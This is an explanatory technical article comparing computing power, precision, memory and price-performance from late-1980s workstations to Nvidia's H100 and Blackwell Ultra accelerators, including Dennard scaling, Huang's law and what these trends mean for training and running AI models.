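# Computing Power per Chip and per Dollar from 1990s Workstations to Modern AI Accelerators, and What It Implies for AI

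## The machines compared and the units used

Computing power is the rate at which a machine does arithmetic. Since about 1990, the computing power of a single chip and the amount a dollar buys have both grown enormously. A desktop workstation of the late 1980s did roughly a million arithmetic operations a second, while Nvidia, the largest maker of chips for artificial intelligence (AI), rates its products at tens of trillions or more. This growth matters to AI because a neural network, the kind of program behind today's systems, consists almost entirely of multiplication and addition. Some writers have concluded that a lack of hardware held AI research back all along, and some that cheap enough hardware will bring human-level AI. Both conclusions start from a ratio between an old machine and a new one, which can be a few hundred or a few billion depending on which machines and quantities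 one compares.

### What the numbers measure

A processor is the chip that carries out a program's instructions. Its clock is a signal that ticks at a fixed rate and paces the work. One megahertz (MHz) is a million ticks a second, and one gigahertz (GHz) is a billion. Clock rate alone is a poor guide to speed because processors differ in how much work they do per tick.

The more useful unit for AI is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one addition or multiplication of numbers with a fractional part. FLOP/s is the number of these per second, written as MFLOP/s for millions, GFLOP/s for billions and TFLOP/s for trillions. The amount of work in a FLOP depends on its precision, the number of bits used to store each number. Precision has fallen from the 64 bits of scientific computing to 32, 16, 8 and even 4 in AI, and a circuit for 4-bit numbers is far smaller than one for 64-bit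 numbers. One rough correction is to multiply the operations per second by the bits per number, which gives bit-operations per second.

Memory capacity is how many bytes the machine's working memory holds, and it limits how large a program or network can run at full speed. Memory bandwidth is how many bytes per second move between memory and processor. A processor is idle part of the time if it can multiply numbers faster than its memory can supply them.

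Peak speed and delivered speed also differ, often by a factor of three to five on the older machines. The best record of this for the 1990s is a long-running list kept by Jack Dongarra, a computer scientist at the University of Tennessee and Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Dongarra (1993), in *Performance of Various Computers Using Standard Linear Equations Software*, reported up to three speeds for each machine, nearly all at 64 bits. The first is measured with LINPACK, a standard program that solves a system of 100 linear equations, with no changes allowed to the code. The second is measured on a system of 1,000 equations, with any tuning allowed. The third is a theoretical peak, an upper limit that Dongarra calls a sort of "speed of light" for the machine. It is calculated, without running a program, by multiplying the number of additions and multiplications the chip can complete per clock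 cycle by the clock rate.

Solving *n* equations takes 2*n*³/3 + 2*n*² operations, or about 687,000 for *n* = 100. The Sun-4/260, a workstation from Sun Microsystems, ran the standard program at 1.1 MFLOP/s, so it took about 0.6 seconds to solve 100 equations. Its peak was 3.3 MFLOP/s, or one operation every five cycles of its 16.67 MHz clock. The DEC 3000-500, built around Digital Equipment Corporation's Alpha chip, had a peak of 150 MFLOP/s, or one operation per cycle of its 150 MHz clock. Its clock was nine times as fast as the Sun's, and its peak speed was 45 times as high. The Alpha reached only 30 MFLOP/s on the unaltered program, and 107 MFLOP/s on the larger problem after hand-tuning.

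Training adjusts a neural network's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until the network performs a task well. Inference is running the trained network. Training takes much more computation, and engineers have long used different hardware for the two. *Robots That See, Part 1* (Lyons, 2025) describes a famous early case. In 1989 Yann LeCun's group at AT&T Bell Labs trained a network on 7,291 example images to read handwritten zip-code digits, which took three days on a Sun-4/260. For inference the group moved the network to a signal-processing chip on a board inside a PC. The chip peaked at 25 MFLOP/s on 32-bit numbers, several times the Sun's peak, and classified more than 30 digits a second. It was in effect an early accelerator, a chip that gives up generality to do many simple calculations quickly. Graphics processors (GPUs) fill that role today.

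### The reference machines

| Machine | Year | Launch price | Clock | Memory | Arithmetic speed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun-4/260 workstation | 1987 | $39,900 | 16.67 MHz | 8 MB at that price | 1.1 MFLOP/s measured, 3.3 peak | 64-bit |
| Sun SPARCstation 10/40 workstation | 1992 | family from $18,495 | 40 MHz | up to 512 MB | 10 MFLOP/s measured, 40 peak | 64-bit |
| Gateway 486DX2-66 PC | 1993 | about $3,000 | 66 MHz | 16 MB | 2.4 MFLOP/s measured | 64-bit |
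| DEC AlphaStation 600 5/333 workstation | about 1995 | – | 333 MHz | – | 153 MFLOP/s measured, 666 peak | 64-bit |
| ThinkPad X13 laptop | 2020 | – | 1.7 GHz | 16 GB | about 110 GFLOP/s peak | 64-bit |
| Desktop PC with Ryzen 5 7600 | 2024 | – | 3.8 GHz | 128 GB | about 365 GFLOP/s peak | 64-bit |
| Nvidia H100 accelerator | 2022 | no list price | about 2 GHz | 80 GB | 67 TFLOP/s peak | 32-bit |
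| Nvidia Blackwell Ultra accelerator (in GB300 systems) | 2025 | no list price | about 2 GHz | 288 GB | 15,000 TFLOP/s peak | 4-bit |

The speeds of the mid-1990s workstations come from Dongarra (2001), a later edition of the same report. The peaks for the laptop and the desktop are calculated on paper by Dongarra's method, multiplying the number of cores (four and six respectively) by 16 operations per core per tick and by the base clock. The H100 figure is the one Lyons uses. The last row is not quite the newest design, because Nvidia has moved on from Blackwell Ultra to Rubin, whose features Kampman (2026) covered in *Nvidia details Rubin architectural optimizations for inference*.

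The Sun's launch price of $39,900 was for a monochrome model with 8 MB of memory, according to Dow Jones News Service's *Sun Microsystems Introduces Sun-4 Series Of Workstations* (1987). The figure usually quoted for the machine is 64 MB. Lyons repeats it in wording that matches the University of Helsinki's *Sun 4/260 "hydra"*, which describes one generously equipped computer. The U.S. price list for December 1988 (Sun Microsystems, 1988) offered the series with 8 or 32 MB as standard and 128 MB at most. It also listed 4 MB of extra memory for a cheaper model, the Sun-3/60, at $3,400. At that rate, going from 8 to 64 MB would have cost $47,600, more than the workstation itself, so $39,900 would not have bought a Sun with 64 MB.

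The price of the 486 is more certain. *Gateway 2000 4DX2-66V* (2023), a collector's account of a well-preserved example, puts it at $3,000 in September 1993 with 16 MB of memory, near the top of the range for a mainstream PC. DOS Days' *Typical PCs Each Year*, a hobbyist history, gives an average price of about $3,310 for PCs with the same chip when they first appeared in 1992. Slater reported in the trade newsletter *Microprocessor Report* that the SPARCstation 10 family was priced "starting at $18,495", which may not be the price of the 40 MHz model.

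The 486's speed is the less certain number. Dongarra's 2001 list has two Gateway machines with the same 66 MHz chip, one at 2.4 MFLOP/s and one at 0.56, because they used different compilers, the programs that translate source code into the processor's own instructions. Dongarra warned readers that the tables "should not be taken too seriously", but they are still much more reliable than advertising. Sun promised the performance of a VAX 8800, a much larger DEC computer, at a tenth of the price, and Dongarra's list supports the performance claim, with the VAX at 0.99 MFLOP/s and the Sun at 1.1.

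### The raw ratios

The ratio of new machines to old ones differs greatly from column to column. The PC rows below use a 486 with 32 MB of memory because someone has run the same program on it and on both newer PCs.

| Pairing | Clock | Memory | Arithmetic speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun-4/260 to H100 | 120× | 10,000× | 20 million× (peak, 64-bit against 32-bit) |
| Sun-4/260 to Blackwell Ultra | 120× | 36,000× | 4.5 billion× (peak, 64-bit against 4-bit) |
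| 486DX2-66 to 2020 laptop | 26× | 500× | 186× (same program) |
| 486DX2-66 to 2024 desktop | 58× | 4,000× | 446× (same program) |

The 4.5 billion figure is mostly true, but a large part of it comes from the change in precision. Measured in bit-operations per second, the same pair differs by a factor of about 280 million, and the Sun and the H100 by about 10 million. This correction is only approximate, because 4-bit numbers are useless for most of the engineering work that people bought a Sun for but often good enough for a neural network.

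The clock column shows the smallest gains because clock rates stopped climbing steeply in the 2000s, when heat limited them. Multiplying the gains across a row would count some of the improvement twice, since a faster clock is one of the causes of faster arithmetic. The memory gain also depends heavily on the starting point. With the 64 MB Helsinki machine as the baseline, the rise to an H100 is 1,250-fold instead of 10,000-fold.

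### Which machines belong together

A Sun-4/260 and a Blackwell Ultra chip are different kinds of object. The Sun was a complete computer with a screen, built for one person's desk-side work, and Sun's launch announcement listed mechanical design, circuit layout, molecular modelling and AI development among its markets. An accelerator is a component that cannot start up without a host computer, and the GB300 version ships in liquid-cooled racks of 72 chips that need a data centre's power supply. An accelerator also reaches its rated speed only on work that splits into thousands of identical calculations. LeCun's network was too small to use more than a small fraction of an H100, so the chip could not repeat his three days of training in the roughly one hundredth of a second that the 20-million-fold ratio implies.

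Comparing PCs with other PCs is fairer. Yeo, a programmer who collects old computers, adapted a small language model, a program that generates text, to run under MS-DOS, the PC operating system of the 1980s and early 1990s. Language models produce text in tokens, which are often parts of words. The smallest version of the model, with 260,000 parameters, produced 2.08 tokens a second on a 66 MHz 486 PC, compared with 386 tokens a second on the 2020 laptop and 927 on the 2024 desktop. Unlike the peak figures, these speeds were measured on the same code.

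They also understate the desktop's advantage over the 486. MS-DOS uses only one of the desktop's six cores, and Yeo compiled the program for processors going back to the Intel 386, so it never uses the instructions that let a modern core do many operations in one clock cycle. Software written for the desktop would widen the gap a great deal, though it is hard to say by how much. Dividing the desktop's 365 GFLOP/s peak by the 486's measured 2.4 MFLOP/s gives about 150,000, but no real program reaches that peak. For software that uses the whole machine, the ratio between the two PCs therefore lies somewhere between a few hundred and roughly 150,000, depending on the program.

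The other fair comparison holds the price constant after adjusting for inflation. *Gateway 2000 4DX2-66V* converts the PC's $3,000 into more than $6,300 of 2023 money, a factor of 2.1. The same factor turns the Sun's $39,900 into about $84,000, and the true figure is higher because the factor leaves out inflation between 1987 and 1993. That much money would buy a server with at least one H100. The Sun and a single H100 are therefore a reasonable match by price, though they differ in form and purpose. Between them, peak speed increases by a factor of about 20 million, or about 10 million when measured in bit-operations.

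The price of the older machine also affects the comparison. The 1993 Gateway PC was about twice as fast as the 1987 Sun workstation on Dongarra's test and cost less than a thirteenth as much, so it delivered 29 times the speed per dollar, before adjusting for inflation. A writer can therefore report a much larger gain by starting from the Sun than from the Gateway, and describe either starting point as "around 1990".

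Comparing PCs with PCs is the right way to judge what an ordinary user's computer can do. Machines of equal price are the better comparison for judging what a research group can afford, because training a network depends on how much arithmetic a budget buys. The desktop-to-data-centre ratio is useful for neither purpose unless the prices happen to match.

### Turning a ratio into a rate

A ratio says nothing about pace until one divides by time, and for growth that compounds the natural measure is the doubling time. If a quantity grows by a factor *G* over a number of years, it has doubled log₂ *G* times, so

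doubling time = years ÷ log₂ *G*

Peak arithmetic speed rose from 3.3 million operations per second on the Sun-4/260 in 1987 to 67 trillion on the H100 in 2022, a factor of 20.3 million. That is 24.3 doublings in 35 years, or one every 1.44 years (about 17 months).

The doubling time is less sensitive to error than the ratio it comes from, because it depends on the ratio's logarithm. If the peak-speed ratio were wrong by a factor of two, the count of 24 doublings would change by one, and the doubling time would change by less than a month. Errors matter more when the ratio is small. Yeo's 446-fold gain is only 8.8 doublings, so a fourfold error, which a compiler can cause, would shift the doubling time by about a quarter.

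The formula also assumes steady growth, but the values in some of these columns did not grow steadily. Over the same 35 years, the clock rate rose 120-fold, doubling every five years on average. It rose 20-fold in the roughly eight years from the Sun to the AlphaStation, doubling in under two years, but from the AlphaStation to the 2024 desktop each doubling took more than eight years.

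## How one chip became faster

The peak arithmetic speed of a chip is the product of three numbers:

peak speed = clock rate × arithmetic units × operations per unit per cycle

Chip makers disagree about what counts as a unit, so analysts often combine the last two numbers into one, operations per cycle. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses this shorter form to compare generations of AI chips from the Chinese company Huawei. The table below applies it to some of the reference machines.

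| Machine | Clock | Operations per cycle | Where they come from | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun-4/260 (1987) | 16.67 MHz | 0.2 | one operation every 5 cycles | 3.3 MFLOP/s, 64-bit |
| 486DX2-66 (1993) | 66 MHz | 0.036 | one operation every 28 cycles | 2.4 MFLOP/s, 64-bit, measured |
| AlphaStation 600 5/333 (about 1995) | 333 MHz | 2 | one core | 666 MFLOP/s, 64-bit |
| Desktop with Ryzen 5 7600 (2024) | 3.8 GHz | 96 | 6 cores × 16 | 365 GFLOP/s, 64-bit |
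| H100, ordinary cores (2022) | 1.98 GHz | 33,792 | 16,896 cores × 2 | 67 TFLOP/s, 32-bit |
| H100, matrix units (2022) | about 2 GHz | about 500,000 | Tensor Cores | 990 TFLOP/s, 16-bit |
| Blackwell Ultra, matrix units (2025) | about 2 GHz | about 7.5 million | Tensor Cores | 15,000 TFLOP/s, 4-bit |

According to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026), the faster version of the H100 has 16,896 ordinary 32-bit cores, each able to do one multiplication and one addition per cycle. Together they do 33,792 operations per cycle, so 67 TFLOP/s implies a clock rate of 1.98 GHz. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI chips, gives a peak of 990 TFLOP/s for the chip's separate matrix units. That is about half a million operations per cycle, which would take a 486 about a fifth of a second.

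Clock rate contributed more to the early speedup, but later gains came mostly from doing more operations per cycle. From the Sun to the AlphaStation, the clock rate rose 20-fold and operations per cycle rose 10-fold. Over the roughly 27 years from the AlphaStation to the H100's matrix units, the clock rate rose sixfold and operations per cycle rose 250,000-fold, partly because the numbers shrank from 64 bits to 16.

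### Dennard scaling

A chip computes with transistors, microscopic electrical switches that engineers wire together into gates, the circuits that perform single steps of logic. Each time a gate switches, it charges or drains its capacitance, the small store of electric charge in its wires and transistors, and the energy ends up as heat. This energy is proportional to the capacitance times the square of the supply voltage. A chip's power is therefore roughly

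power = number of gates × capacitance per gate × voltage² × clock rate

In 1974 Robert Dennard of IBM and several colleagues worked out what happens to this product when every dimension of a transistor and its voltage shrink by the same factor, κ. A typical value of κ was 1.4 for each new generation of manufacturing. The National Research Council's *Dennard Scaling and Implications* (2012) goes through the terms for a fixed area of chip:

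- The number of gates rises by κ², or about 2, because each gate is both shorter and narrower.
- The capacitance of each gate falls by κ, because its wires are shorter.
- The clock rate can rise by κ, because a smaller gate switches sooner.
- The voltage falls by κ, so its square falls by κ².

Multiplying the four changes gives κ² × 1/κ × κ × 1/κ² = 1, so each generation gave designers twice as many gates, running 40% faster, for the same heat per square millimetre. The heat stayed the same because the energy of each switching event fell by a factor of κ³, or about 2.7, exactly offsetting the extra gates and speed.

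Dennard scaling describes how fast a chip's transistors can all run without overheating. It is separate from Moore's law, Intel co-founder Gordon Moore's observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Transistor counts kept rising long after Dennard scaling failed, and this difference explains most of how AI chips developed.

*CPU DB* (Danowitz et al., 2012) compiles specifications of 790 processors released by 17 manufacturers over 40 years. In the 25 years after Intel released its 386 chip in 1985, the area of a transistor shrank almost 4,000-fold and the number of transistors per chip grew 16,000-fold, doubling every 1.8 years. The count grew faster than the transistors shrank partly because chips got bigger, from 103 to as much as 296 square millimetres.

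Manufacturers never followed Dennard's recipe closely, mainly because of the voltage. Through the 1980s and into the 1990s they kept it at 5 volts so that new chips would work with existing parts. If the voltage does not fall, the last term in the product is 1 and heat per unit of area doubles each generation. Heat can rise even faster, because gates also switch faster at a fixed voltage. In a table from University of Notre Dame lecture slides, the clock rate rises by κ² in this case, so heat per unit of area rises by κ³. *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, 2005) explains that the industry coped with the extra heat by switching to CMOS, a type of circuit that draws large currents only while it switches. A CMOS processor used about a tenth of the power of a similar chip of the older type, and that saving lasted about four generations.

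From the mid-1990s, voltages fell. Horowitz and colleagues describe the decline as roughly proportional to transistor feature size, as Dennard's rule requires. In the curve that Danowitz and colleagues later fitted to a larger set of chips, voltage falls only with the square root of feature size. At that rate, heat per area still rises by a factor of κ each generation.

Designers also raised clock rates much faster than the gates were speeding up, by splitting the work into smaller steps. A pipeline divides the handling of each instruction into stages, like an assembly line, so a new instruction can enter before the previous one has finished. The less work each stage does, the faster the clock can run. The 386 had two stages, while the Prescott version of the Pentium 4 had more than 30. Danowitz and colleagues estimate that with faster gates alone, processors in 2012 would have run at only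 about 500 MHz.

The same formula also gives the increase in heat. From the 386 to a Pentium 4, features shrank 16-fold, the voltage fell about fourfold and the clock rate rose 200-fold, so heat per unit of area should have risen by a factor of 16² × 1/16 × 200 × 1/4² = 200. The measured rise was about 32-fold. Better circuit design accounts for the difference, including clock gating, which stops the clock signal in idle parts of the chip.

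### Why clock rates stopped rising

Leakage current limited how far engineers could lower a chip's supply voltage. A transistor turns on when its input voltage passes a threshold, and to keep a chip fast at a lower supply voltage, engineers have to lower the threshold too. But a transistor that is switched off still leaks a little current, and this leakage grows exponentially as the threshold falls. How quickly it grows depends on the thermal voltage, which depends on temperature and is about 26 millivolts at room temperature for a transistor of any size.

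In one of Horowitz and colleagues' examples, cutting leakage 100-fold requires raising the threshold voltage by about 160 millivolts, so each 80-millivolt reduction multiplies leakage by ten. A supply of about 1 volt leaves room for very few such reductions. Some leakage is worth accepting for speed, and the most energy-efficient design loses about 30% as much power to leakage as it uses for switching. Once designers reached that point, lowering the threshold further gained them nothing. Supply voltages hardly fell after the 130-nanometre generation of the early 2000s.

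*Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (The Shape of Code, 2026) describes a second limit. The insulating layer inside each transistor had become less than seven atoms thick, and significant current was leaking through it. Manufacturers solved this in 2007 with new insulators such as hafnium oxide, but clock rates did not start climbing again. The article dates the end of clock growth to 2007, whereas Danowitz and colleagues describe clock rates as stagnant since 2000 and place the "power wall" at about 2005. The growth seems to have faded over several years.

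Heat was a bigger obstacle than transistor speed. Danowitz and colleagues confirm that gates kept getting faster, but designers went back to shorter pipelines that did more work per stage and used less energy. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) also gives power as the main reason for the slowdown.

Holding the clock rate constant only partly solves the problem. If voltage also stays constant, each new generation has κ² times as many gates in the same area, each with 1/κ of the capacitance, so by the formula heat per unit of area still rises by a factor of κ, or 40%. Later chips got some of their speed by using more power. Nvidia's first data-centre GPU, the C870 of 2007, was rated at 171 watts, compared with 1,100 watts for the B300, a Blackwell Ultra product, in 2025.

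### More operations in each cycle

Designers had more transistors to use every two years but could not run them at a faster clock speed, so they had to make chips do more things at once. One argument for many simple units over one elaborate processor is Pollack's rule, a rule of thumb that a processor's performance grows with the square root of its complexity. Data from Danowitz and colleagues support it. Under this rule, doubling the transistors in one processor makes it about 1.4 times as fast, while using the extra transistors for a second copy doubles the speed if the work can be split.

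The other argument, from Horowitz and colleagues, is that parallel units can save energy. Two units at half the clock rate do as much work as one at the full rate, and slower circuits can run at a lower voltage. If the voltage could drop by 30%, the pair would use 2 × ½ × 0.7² = 0.49 of the original power. The saving is smaller in practice because distributing the numbers and collecting the results also takes energy, and it disappears if there is not enough work to keep both units busy.

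This parallelism increased in steps across the machines in the table. The 486 completed one arithmetic operation every 28 cycles on Dongarra's test, partly because it also had to fetch and store numbers. Pipelining, which also allows a faster clock, lets an arithmetic unit begin a new operation every cycle, as in the DEC 3000-500. The AlphaStation reached two operations per cycle.

Vector instructions, which apply the same operation to several numbers packed side by side, came next. Each core in the 2024 desktop has two vector units, and each unit can work on four 64-bit numbers in one 256-bit vector. Each number gets a multiplication and an addition, so a core can do 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 operations per cycle, and six cores can do 96.

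Ordinary software also became faster, though by much less. Danowitz and colleagues removed the effect of faster transistors from their data and found that better processor design and software had still improved performance about a hundredfold since the 386. Some of this gain came from better compilers, which raised scores on one standard test 18-fold on an unchanged processor design. A post on the blog of ACCU, a programmers' association, plots 9,161 later benchmark results, in which performance kept rising after clock rates stopped increasing.

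GPUs took parallelism much further because drawing an image repeats the same calculation for millions of points. Until 2006, Nvidia's chips had separate circuits for separate stages of drawing. That year the company replaced them with a large pool of identical cores that programmers could also use for other arithmetic. Groups of cores execute the same instruction on different data, so the chip needs far less control circuitry per core than a PC processor does. The H100's full design has 18,432 of these 32-bit cores, but Nvidia sells every H100 with some switched off so that it can use chips with defective cores.

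Even on a GPU, arithmetic used only a small part of the energy. *Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023), by Nvidia's chief scientist, gives figures for an older manufacturing process. One 16-bit multiply-add takes 1.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while fetching and decoding the instruction and collecting its inputs takes another 30, or 20 times as much. On a complex PC-style processor, overhead makes up an even larger share, 99.99% of the energy of a simple addition. Designers can reduce this share by making each instruction do more arithmetic.

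Running a neural network consists mostly of multiplying matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. In 2017, Nvidia's V100 chip introduced Tensor Cores, units built for this task. Each first-generation Tensor Core multiplied two 4 × 4 matrices of 16-bit numbers and added a third matrix to the product. Each of the 16 entries in the result took four multiplications and four additions, so the unit performed 64 multiply-adds, or 128 operations, in one cycle. An ordinary core performs one multiply-add per cycle. Later generations of Tensor Cores work on larger matrices. In Dally's figures, the overhead for a matrix instruction uses about 20% as much energy as the arithmetic.

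According to Epoch AI's table of peak speeds, Tensor Cores made the V100 about four times faster at the same 16-bit precision, with about 120 TFLOP/s compared with 31 on its ordinary cores. On the H100, the gain was more than sevenfold, from about 130 to 990 TFLOP/s.

These figures are all peak speeds. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) estimates that AI training typically reaches between 20% and 70% of the peak. Tensor Cores speed up only matrix multiplication, so they don't help with sorting a list or running a word processor.

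### Fewer bits per number

A floating-point number has one bit for its sign, some bits for an exponent that sets its rough size, and the rest for its digits. A 64-bit number holds about 16 decimal digits, and a 32-bit number holds about seven. The standard 16-bit format has five bits for the exponent and ten for the digits, which hold about three decimal digits. A 4-bit number can have at most 16 values.

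Shorter numbers save chip area because a multiplier combines every digit of one number with every digit of the other, much as in long multiplication on paper. Halving the length of both numbers removes about three quarters of the work. In the figures Dally presented, a 32-bit floating-point multiplier occupies 7,700 square micrometres and uses 3.7 picojoules per multiplication, a 16-bit one occupies 1,640 and uses 1.1, and an 8-bit integer multiplier occupies 282 and uses 0.2. Shorter numbers also use less memory and take less time to move, which matters because memory has improved more slowly than arithmetic.

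Halving the number of bits usually only doubles a chip's peak speed, as Del Sozzo and colleagues note. The multipliers shrink enough to allow a larger gain, but it is probably limited by the wiring and storage that feed them, which shrink only in proportion to the bits. Some chips deviate from this pattern. Nvidia's B300 is about three times as fast at 4 bits as at 8, at 14,000 versus 4,500 trillion operations per second. Recent Nvidia chips are often 16 or more times slower at 64 bits than at 32, because AI has little use for such precision. The 64-bit speed of Nvidia's best chips peaked with the H100 in 2022 and has since fallen, and AMD's best 2025 chip is 63 times as fast as the B300 at 64 bits.

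Storing numbers in fewer bits increases rounding error. With 4-bit integers, 1.5 has to be rounded to 1 or 2, an error of 33%. Dally compared this with two other 4-bit formats. The worst-case error is 13% for a small floating-point format and 9% for a logarithmic format, which spaces its values by equal ratios.

Neural networks tolerate such errors because each result is the sum of many products, and the rounding errors partly cancel. Tensor Cores can multiply 16-bit numbers but add the products at 32 bits, which keeps errors from building up in the running total. Nvidia researchers have also given each small group of 16 to 64 numbers its own scale factor, which lets four bits cover whatever range of values the group contains. Training is more sensitive to these errors than inference, and Epoch AI's 2023 report notes that developers often train at higher precision to protect accuracy.

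Bit-operations per second correct for these changes by multiplying peak speed by the number of bits. The H100 shows what the correction does:

| H100 mode | Peak, trillion operations per second | Trillion bit-operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit, ordinary cores | 67 | 2,144 |
| 16-bit, ordinary cores | about 130 | about 2,100 |
| 16-bit, Tensor Cores | 990 | 15,840 |
| 8-bit, Tensor Cores | 1,980 | 15,840 |

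The corrected figure barely changes within each type of core, because the correction removes gains that come only from shorter numbers, but the sevenfold advantage of Tensor Cores remains. Epoch AI's 2023 report puts the H100's gain from 32-bit to 8-bit arithmetic at about 30-fold. Lower precision accounts for a factor of four, and matrix hardware accounts for the rest. A later Epoch AI page gives 59-fold, which matches Nvidia's peak with sparsity, a feature that skips zeros. Sparsity doubles the theoretical peak speed when at least two of every four numbers in a matrix are zero.

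The US government uses the same measure to decide which AI chips companies may export. Its "total processing performance" is a chip's trillions of operations per second without sparsity, counting a multiply-add as two operations, times the bits per number. The result is in trillions of bit-operations per second. The first rule, in October 2022, applied to chips that scored 4,800 or more and had fast connections to other chips. The H100 scores more than three times that threshold.

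Bit-operations are still only a rough measure. A multiplier's area shrinks faster than the number of bits, so the correction only partly removes the advantage of short numbers. The B300 scores 56,000 at 4 bits and 36,000 at 8 because Nvidia built in extra capacity for the shorter format.

### Huang's law

The usual claim about the pace of AI chips is Huang's law, named after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, but it has no fixed wording. A *Wall Street Journal* columnist promoted the name in 2020 for the observation that AI chips "more than double in performance every two years", according to The Chip Letter's *There's a new law going on*. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* cites a version from the same year, a 25-fold improvement every five years, or a doubling every 1.1 years. By 2024 Nvidia was presenting a 1,000-fold gain in eight years, or a doubling every 0.8 years.

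The 2024 version compares the P100 of 2016, at 19 TFLOP/s for 16-bit numbers, with the B200 of 2024, at 20,000 TFLOP/s for 4-bit numbers with sparsity. At 16 bits and without sparsity, Epoch AI's table lists the B200 at about 2,200 TFLOP/s, about 116 times the P100's speed. That is still a doubling every 1.2 years, faster than the long-run trend, because the P100 was the last of Nvidia's leading chips before Tensor Cores, so the comparison includes their entire effect within eight years.

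Nvidia's own breakdown supports the objection. Dally (2024), in *DL Efficiency Through Technology*, traced a 5,000-fold gain over 12 years, from the K20X of 2012 to the B200, to these causes:

| Cause | Gain |
|---|---|
| Number formats, from 32 bits down to 4 | 32× |
| Instructions that do more arithmetic, such as those for matrices | 12.5× |
| Smaller transistors | 3× |
| Sparsity | 2× |
| Larger chips | 2× |

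Together, the factors multiply to a 4,800-fold gain. The largest is the change in number formats, without which the gain is 150-fold, a doubling every 1.7 years instead of every year. Counting bit-operations instead, which means dividing by eight for the change from 32 bits to 4, leaves a gain of about 630-fold, a doubling every 1.3 years. The two corrections differ because Dally's factor for number formats includes the full saving in circuitry from shorter numbers, not just the reduction in bits. Smaller transistors contributed only a factor of three, whereas Danowitz and colleagues found that faster transistors and better processor design had contributed about equally to the gains of earlier processors. Designers doubled the chip size by joining two chips, each as large as the manufacturing equipment allows, so that they work as one.

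### The MIT study of Nvidia's chips

Del Sozzo and colleagues at the MIT research group FutureTech measured progress separately at each numerical precision, using specifications for 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs, from the C870 of 2007 to the B300 of 2025. They took each chip's highest peak speed at that precision, from Tensor Cores where it has them and from ordinary cores where it does not, and fitted a constant rate of exponential growth. The rates below leave out sparsity, which would add about 10 percentage points a year at 16 and 32 bits.

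| Precision | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 62.3% | 1.43 years |
| 32-bit | 51.4% | 1.67 years |
| 64-bit, chips with many 64-bit units | 40.1% | 2.05 years |
| 64-bit, chips with few 64-bit units | 20.1% | 3.79 years |

The researchers also tracked only the fastest chip of each year and found that its 16-bit speed grew by 68.7% a year, doubling every 1.32 years. Intel's desktop processors improved only slightly faster in the late 1990s, when Dennard scaling was most productive. The newer gains, however, came with increases in the prices and power ratings of the fastest GPUs. The added power accounts for only a small part of the improvement, since 16-bit speed per watt still doubled every 1.57 years.

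Huang's law in its 2024 form implies growth of 138% a year, 65 percentage points more than the highest rate in the study, which is for 16-bit with sparsity. The researchers object that Nvidia's calculation uses only five chips or chip designs and switches to number formats with fewer bits. They add that it is particularly misleading as a forecast, because the number of bits cannot keep falling. This seems right, though developers whose models run well at 4 bits do get the extra speed. They cannot expect the same gain again.

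The study itself mixes precisions in places. Nvidia's chips had no 16-bit hardware before 2016, so the 16-bit series uses their 32-bit speeds for earlier years, on the grounds that those chips could only imitate 16-bit arithmetic in software. As a result, one of the series' roughly dozen doublings since 2007 comes purely from using shorter numbers. Without it, the doubling time would be about 1.55 years. The 32-bit series has a similar problem because it includes the Tensor Core format TF32, which uses only 19 bits.

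Epoch AI's estimates are lower. Its 2023 report covered 47 accelerators and found that 32-bit speed doubled every 2.3 years. In its later data, 16-bit speed grew 36% a year, also a doubling every 2.3 years, compared with 62% a year in the MIT group's data. Del Sozzo and colleagues give two reasons for the difference. Epoch AI includes chips from many makers and gives rarely used ones the same weight as best-selling Nvidia products. It also tracks Tensor Cores and ordinary cores separately, so neither trend includes the jump from one to the other. The MIT group combines them because they compete for the same space on the chip.

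The second reason has a large effect. In Epoch AI's table, the 32-bit speed of the ordinary cores in Nvidia's best chips rose from 3.9 TFLOP/s in late 2012 to 80 in 2025, a 20-fold rise, or a doubling every 2.9 years. If the 2025 chip is instead measured by its TF32 speed on Tensor Cores, the rise is about 300-fold, or a doubling every 1.5 years. Counting TF32 as 19 bits instead of 32 lengthens the doubling time only to about 1.7 years, so most of the gap between the two rates comes from matrix hardware. The MIT group's method gives the better estimate for neural networks, which can use that hardware. The slower rate applies to 32-bit programs that do not consist of matrix multiplication.

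## Memory size, memory speed and memory prices

A chip reaches its peak speed only when its arithmetic units always have numbers to work on. In a language model, those numbers are mostly parameters, which are stored in memory chips outside the processor. The size of that memory determines which models a machine can run, and its bandwidth often determines how fast they run. Both have improved much more slowly than arithmetic speed, and in 2026 memory also became several times more expensive.

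### How much memory a model needs

The memory a model needs is

memory = parameters × bytes per parameter + working space

The first term depends on how many bits the machine uses for each parameter, with eight bits to a byte.

| Parameters | 32-bit | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 million | 60 MB | 30 MB | 15 MB | 7.5 MB |
| 1 billion | 4 GB | 2 GB | 1 GB | 0.5 GB |
| 1 trillion | 4 TB | 2 TB | 1 TB | 0.5 TB |

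Some of the older reference machines could hold 15 million parameters in memory. A Sun-4/260 with the basic 8 MB could not, because even at 4 bits the parameters would leave almost no room for the operating system. With 64 MB it could hold them easily at 16 bits, and with the maximum of 128 MB it could hold them at 32 bits. The Gateway 486, with 16 MB, would need 4-bit parameters.

In practice, a billion parameters would not fit on any of these early machines. The SPARCstation 10 took up to 512 MB of memory, barely more than the parameters occupy at 4 bits each. The 2020 laptop, with 16 GB, can hold them at any of these precisions.

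No single machine in the reference table can hold a trillion parameters. Storing them at 4 bits each takes two Blackwell Ultra chips or seven H100s, and storing them at 16 bits takes seven Blackwell Ultras or 25 H100s. Nvidia's newest system, a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs, has 20.7 TB of memory according to Nvidia's specification page, enough for five copies of all trillion parameters at 32 bits.

A computer can run a model that does not fit in memory by reading the parameters from disk for every token. But a drive that reads 5 GB a second would take 100 seconds to read the 500 GB of a trillion-parameter model stored at 4 bits per parameter.

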